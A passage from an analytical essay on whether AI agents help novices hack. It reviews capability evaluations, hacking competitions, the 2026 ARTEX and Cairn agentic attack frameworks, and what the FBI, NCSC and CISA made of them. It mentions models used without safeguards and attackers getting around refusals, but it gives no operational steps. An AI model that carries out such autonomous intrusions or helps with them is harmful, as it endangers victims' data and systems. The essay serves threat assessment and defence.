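The retest had no control group either, so its results could only be compared with those of the earlier trial. This hardly matters for the harder challenges, because sampling error can't explain a jump from almost no successes to complete success. A bigger problem is that in one run, a model used progress another model had already made on the same target. RAND reasonably presents this as a warning about breaches that companies only partly clean up, but it also means that at least one run was easier than the task the human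 participants faced.

The biggest gap in these experiments is the lack of defenders to watch the targets and cut off the attacker. RAND wants future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used one possible format, a contest in which AI agents attacked their opponents while defending identical systems, but it too tested agents rather than beginners using them.

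Agents have also solved the programs from the reverse-engineering trial. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on them and compared the results with those of the original 48 participants, whom they ranked by marks per minute. Three models did about as well as the best ten people and worked four to seven times faster.

| Average score out of seven | First program | Second program |
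|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The instructions described the challenge but suggested no strategy, so someone from the bottom ten who pasted them into one of these agents and submitted its answer would presumably have scored about six. That would be far more uplift than the 2024 chatbots gave anyone in the original trial. However, both programs are small, and the paper on the original trial explains how to solve them, so the solutions may have been in the training data of some of the newer models.

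### Beginners with agents

Hacking competitions provide some mixed evidence about how agents affect less skilled people. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day Hack The Box contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse, which is the opposite of what the reverse-engineering trial found.

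But the teams decided for themselves whether to use AI, so the groups being compared aren't similar. Teams also had to get their agents working on 36 challenges in nine technical fields, and experts are likely to be better at setting agents up and checking their answers. The result is a reason to doubt that beginners benefit as much from an agent as RAND's researchers did, although better agents need less setup and checking.

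In *Skill or Shortcut*, CyLab Academy describes a competition where novices had begun to attempt kinds of challenges that had previously defeated most of them, and where challenges were being solved faster. The academy considers AI the most plausible main cause. Some participants in 2026 used agents, which submitted many wrong answers faster than any person could type. A wrong answer has little consequence in a competition, but that much failed activity on a real network might alert the defenders.

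The closest study to the missing experiment is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study of one novice who used an agentic offensive framework, which is software that connects a language model to hacking tools. The study compared the novice's results with those of 29 earlier competitors, but one person is too few to estimate uplift.

### What the best models can do alone

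AISI tests models without human partners, which can't measure uplift directly but indicates how much of the work a novice could leave to an agent. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier and was one of the two models in RAND's retest. Anthropic can ban a novice who misuses Claude, but no company can withdraw GLM-5.2 from people who have downloaded it.

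AISI also tests models on cyber ranges. In its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps that models completed in a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026. Models also got further when AISI gave them more computing power, which someone who knows nothing about hacking can buy, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

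Two models beat AISI's hardest range, the result behind the NCSC's December warning. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that they were OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The range imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had hardened the network, which it calls Zero Energy, and the models compromised it autonomously, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

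AISI planted no flaws, so the result avoids one common objection to capture-the-flag results, that the designers have always left a way in. But AISI's specialists set up the test, and it had no human participants whose results with and without the models could be compared. Even a beginner with full use of such a model could expect the same result only if the attack never required a decision that the beginner couldn't make.

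## The ARTEX attacks of 2026

None of these experiments tested a beginner with an agent against a real company's defences. Real attacks came closer to such a test in the autumn of 2026, when many attackers began using ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework. The user types in a target and a goal, such as breaking into a company's network. Sabin (2026) explains in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that agents then plan the attack, run the tools, share what they find and change tactics when something fails. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

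A developer called "Autumn-27" published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub for use in authorised security tests. The FBI's alert of 13 November dates the release to July 2026, while Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) gives August. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints most of the alert. Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The developer denied responsibility for their crimes and took the software down on 8 October. Copies, adapted versions and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO still circulate.

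### The attackers and their skill

The best-documented attacks hit South Korean financial institutions, including Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) places them between late September and early October. According to the FBI, the attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that some of the attacks also exposed credit card details and caused outages.

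The US security company CrowdStrike identified the infrastructure behind the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left directories there open to anyone, and they contained ARTEX settings and Claude Code session histories. A beginner might well make that mistake, but skilled hackers can be careless too. The attacker had also run several models side by side, which takes some technical confidence.

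The attacker's motive is also unclear. The FBI calls the attacks financially motivated, but BleepingComputer reported that the attacker's records showed no specific plan to make money. Breaking into several banks without such a plan would be odd for a professional criminal, but it doesn't show that the person is unskilled. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) describes the suspect as probably a 26-year-old in China. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm this identification. Even if it is right, we don't know how much this person could have done without AI.

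The attackers in two other large campaigns were probably not novices. One campaign compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, and led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed it to Chinese state-backed actors. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the other to an espionage group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Sabin reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Both figures count attempts or targets, so successful break-ins may be far fewer.

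Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that ARTEX was also reportedly behind an October incident that compromised the European Commission. He does not give the incident's scale or identify the attacker, so the case provides no evidence about novices. The same is true of the attacks that two technology companies, Railway and Chainstack, reported in November.

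The clearest evidence about unskilled attackers comes from Cairn, a similar framework. The consulting firm NorForge found Cairn control panels that criminals had forgotten to secure, so it could read their prompts and see what Cairn did with them. The security writer Adrian Sanabria summarises the results in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026). Some prompts were as crude as "fetch credit cards" or "fetch crypto", and Cairn found both, but it failed about 90% of the time. The criminals spent $4.17 per target and about $50 per successful hack, or about one success for every 12 targets.

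Even with a failure rate that high, an attacker can succeed by trying many targets. If each target offers the same one-in-twelve chance and the attempts are independent, attacking thirty targets costs about $125 and gives a 93% chance of at least one success.

Someone who can only ask for credit cards would probably have failed with a conventional hacking tool. If so, nearly all of that one-in-twelve chance is uplift. But a short prompt may come from a person who knows more than they type, and these criminals had adapted tools from hacking competitions to work with Cairn, which suggests at least some experience. NorForge saw only those who had left their panels open, so its sample probably overrepresents careless users.

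### Two official readings

The FBI's alert contains the strongest official claim about novices, that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Eleven days later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but played down their novelty. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a similar position on 30 November in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. The agencies' positions are easier to compare if we separate ability, volume and novelty.

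| Does AI give attackers… | FBI | NCSC | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| new abilities? | Yes, even with minimal expertise | The agents' tools add nothing for a typical attacker | Not addressed |
| more speed or volume? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| new techniques or weaknesses to exploit? | No, "familiar techniques" | No | No |

The agencies agree about volume and novelty. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes a post on X in which the FBI described criminals and states running "familiar techniques" at "machine speed".

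The apparent disagreement about ability mostly disappears when the NCSC's claim is read closely. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the NCSC was referring to the tools the agents run, which are common, off-the-shelf security software. A typical attacker already has these tools and can use them. A novice can download them too, but needs the agent's help to use them well. The NCSC also wrote that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability".

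Both readings can therefore be true, but this doesn't show that the FBI's is. The alert describes two campaigns as notable, the South Korean attacks and the ConnectWise compromise. The first attacker's skill is unknown, and the second had state backing. The FBI's claim about minimal expertise seems to rest more on how little ARTEX requires of its user than on any case in which a beginner did serious damage. The Cairn prompts and RAND's retest, in which an agent solved whole attack chains from simple prompts, make the claim plausible.

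The agreement on novelty may also need a qualification. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers using Cairn had allegedly discovered a zero-day flaw while breaching universities in Asia (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Even if they did, one new flaw is not a new kind of attack, and the discovery doesn't show what beginners can find.

CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal, state and local agencies and in critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. CISA didn't discuss the attackers' skill in its alert, but it referred readers to the FBI's alert.

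On 5 December the FBI extended its warning beyond ARTEX. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and reports campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that a Trump administration executive order requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It adds that the FBI did not identify the victims or the attackers. The notice therefore strengthens the evidence that such attacks are widespread, but not the November claim about novices.

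That November claim goes further than some earlier official warnings. In June the Five Eyes alliance, which includes US intelligence agencies, warned that the best AI models could transform cyber operations within months, but that forecast didn't address which attackers would gain most. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had linked the danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", as The Record reported. But he was writing about finding hidden flaws in widely used software, which is harder than finding a password left in public view. A novice with ARTEX might therefore be able to find an exposed password but not a hidden flaw.

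### Counting attacks and consoles

The NCSC gave no figure for its "marked rise", but the rise seems to have been sudden. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the record number of software fixes had not brought a comparable increase in attacks. By the end of November, firms that help companies recover from break-ins told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier.

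Those firms count breaches of every kind, so the increase isn't all due to AI, let alone to beginners using AI. Attacks with ARTEX are also unusually easy to identify as AI-assisted. The FBI tells defenders to look for the word "artex" in file names and network traffic, so part of the rise in AI-assisted attacks may come from defenders recognising attacks they would previously have recorded as ordinary hacking.

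Counts of ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people control the software, need even more care. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 1,600 exposed consoles by early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 consoles, from data covering 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer had taken ARTEX down, which is good evidence that the removal didn't stop the software spreading.

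The number of ARTEX consoles found by scanners is poor evidence of how many people attack others with it. Security researchers and professional testers run ARTEX too, and one attacker can run several consoles. Because the count covers nearly six months, it may also include an installation twice if its address changed. But scanners can't detect consoles behind a firewall, so the true number of installations is probably higher. Nobody has published enough to work out whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

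### Cheap models

ARTEX is of little use without a capable model that will do what the attacker asks. DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators have examined. The FBI attributes their popularity to their capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards against this kind of use.

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so other companies can host them and sell access, and an attacker doesn't need the hardware or knowledge to run them. CrowdStrike thinks the South Korean attacker reached DeepSeek through one of these companies. If one host cuts off a customer, the customer can go to another.

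This probably matters more to novices than to professionals. If a model refuses to help, a professional can do the work by hand or find a way around the refusal, but a beginner may give up. Open-weight models have also improved, and Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that they were getting close to the capabilities of the best models.

Criminals also get cheap AI by stealing access to it. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys customers use to access AI models, then using the stolen access to look for more keys. Better control of open-weight models would not stop this. The NCSC likewise blames both "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers for the low cost of attacks.

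### The shortage of attackers

Low cost matters even if the techniques are old, because the supply of attackers used to limit the number of attacks. Sanabria's example is the theft of Uber's data in 2016. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and the script found more than 100,000 that worked. They sorted the affected companies by popularity and attacked Uber. Sanabria writes that they had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest.

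He concludes that there have long been more easy targets than attackers to exploit them, and that an ordinary company's best protection was the small chance that anyone would choose it. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar argument from Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems. Skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automated scans. But an agent can examine a small company's forgotten websites and old software as thoroughly as a human expert would examine a bank's.

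However, the Uber hackers were short of time rather than skill, so an agent would have helped them work through their list without making them more capable. Sanabria had expected AI to help professional gangs more than script kiddies, but now thinks both benefit. His argument explains why attacks could multiply without new techniques, but it doesn't establish whether beginners would carry them out.

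The frameworks are noisy, which gives defenders one clear advantage. They try every password and entry point they find, producing bursts of traffic that monitoring software can easily detect. The advantage shrinks if nobody acts on the alert in time. The FBI knows of intrusions that went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and Roth points out that a company may need an hour just to decide to take a system offline. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that thieves may not care about detection if they can get the data out first. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter.

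Prevention looks more promising. The NCSC wrote that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, because the attackers were exploiting default passwords, missing login checks and credentials that staff had left in published code. CISA recommends similarly conventional measures: taking systems off the internet where possible, installing fixes promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, restricting what each account can do and dividing up the network. These measures should hinder novices most. A professional can take over when the agent runs out of easy openings, but someone who typed "fetch credit cards" can only try another target. There are still plenty of those, because many organisations haven't taken these precautions.
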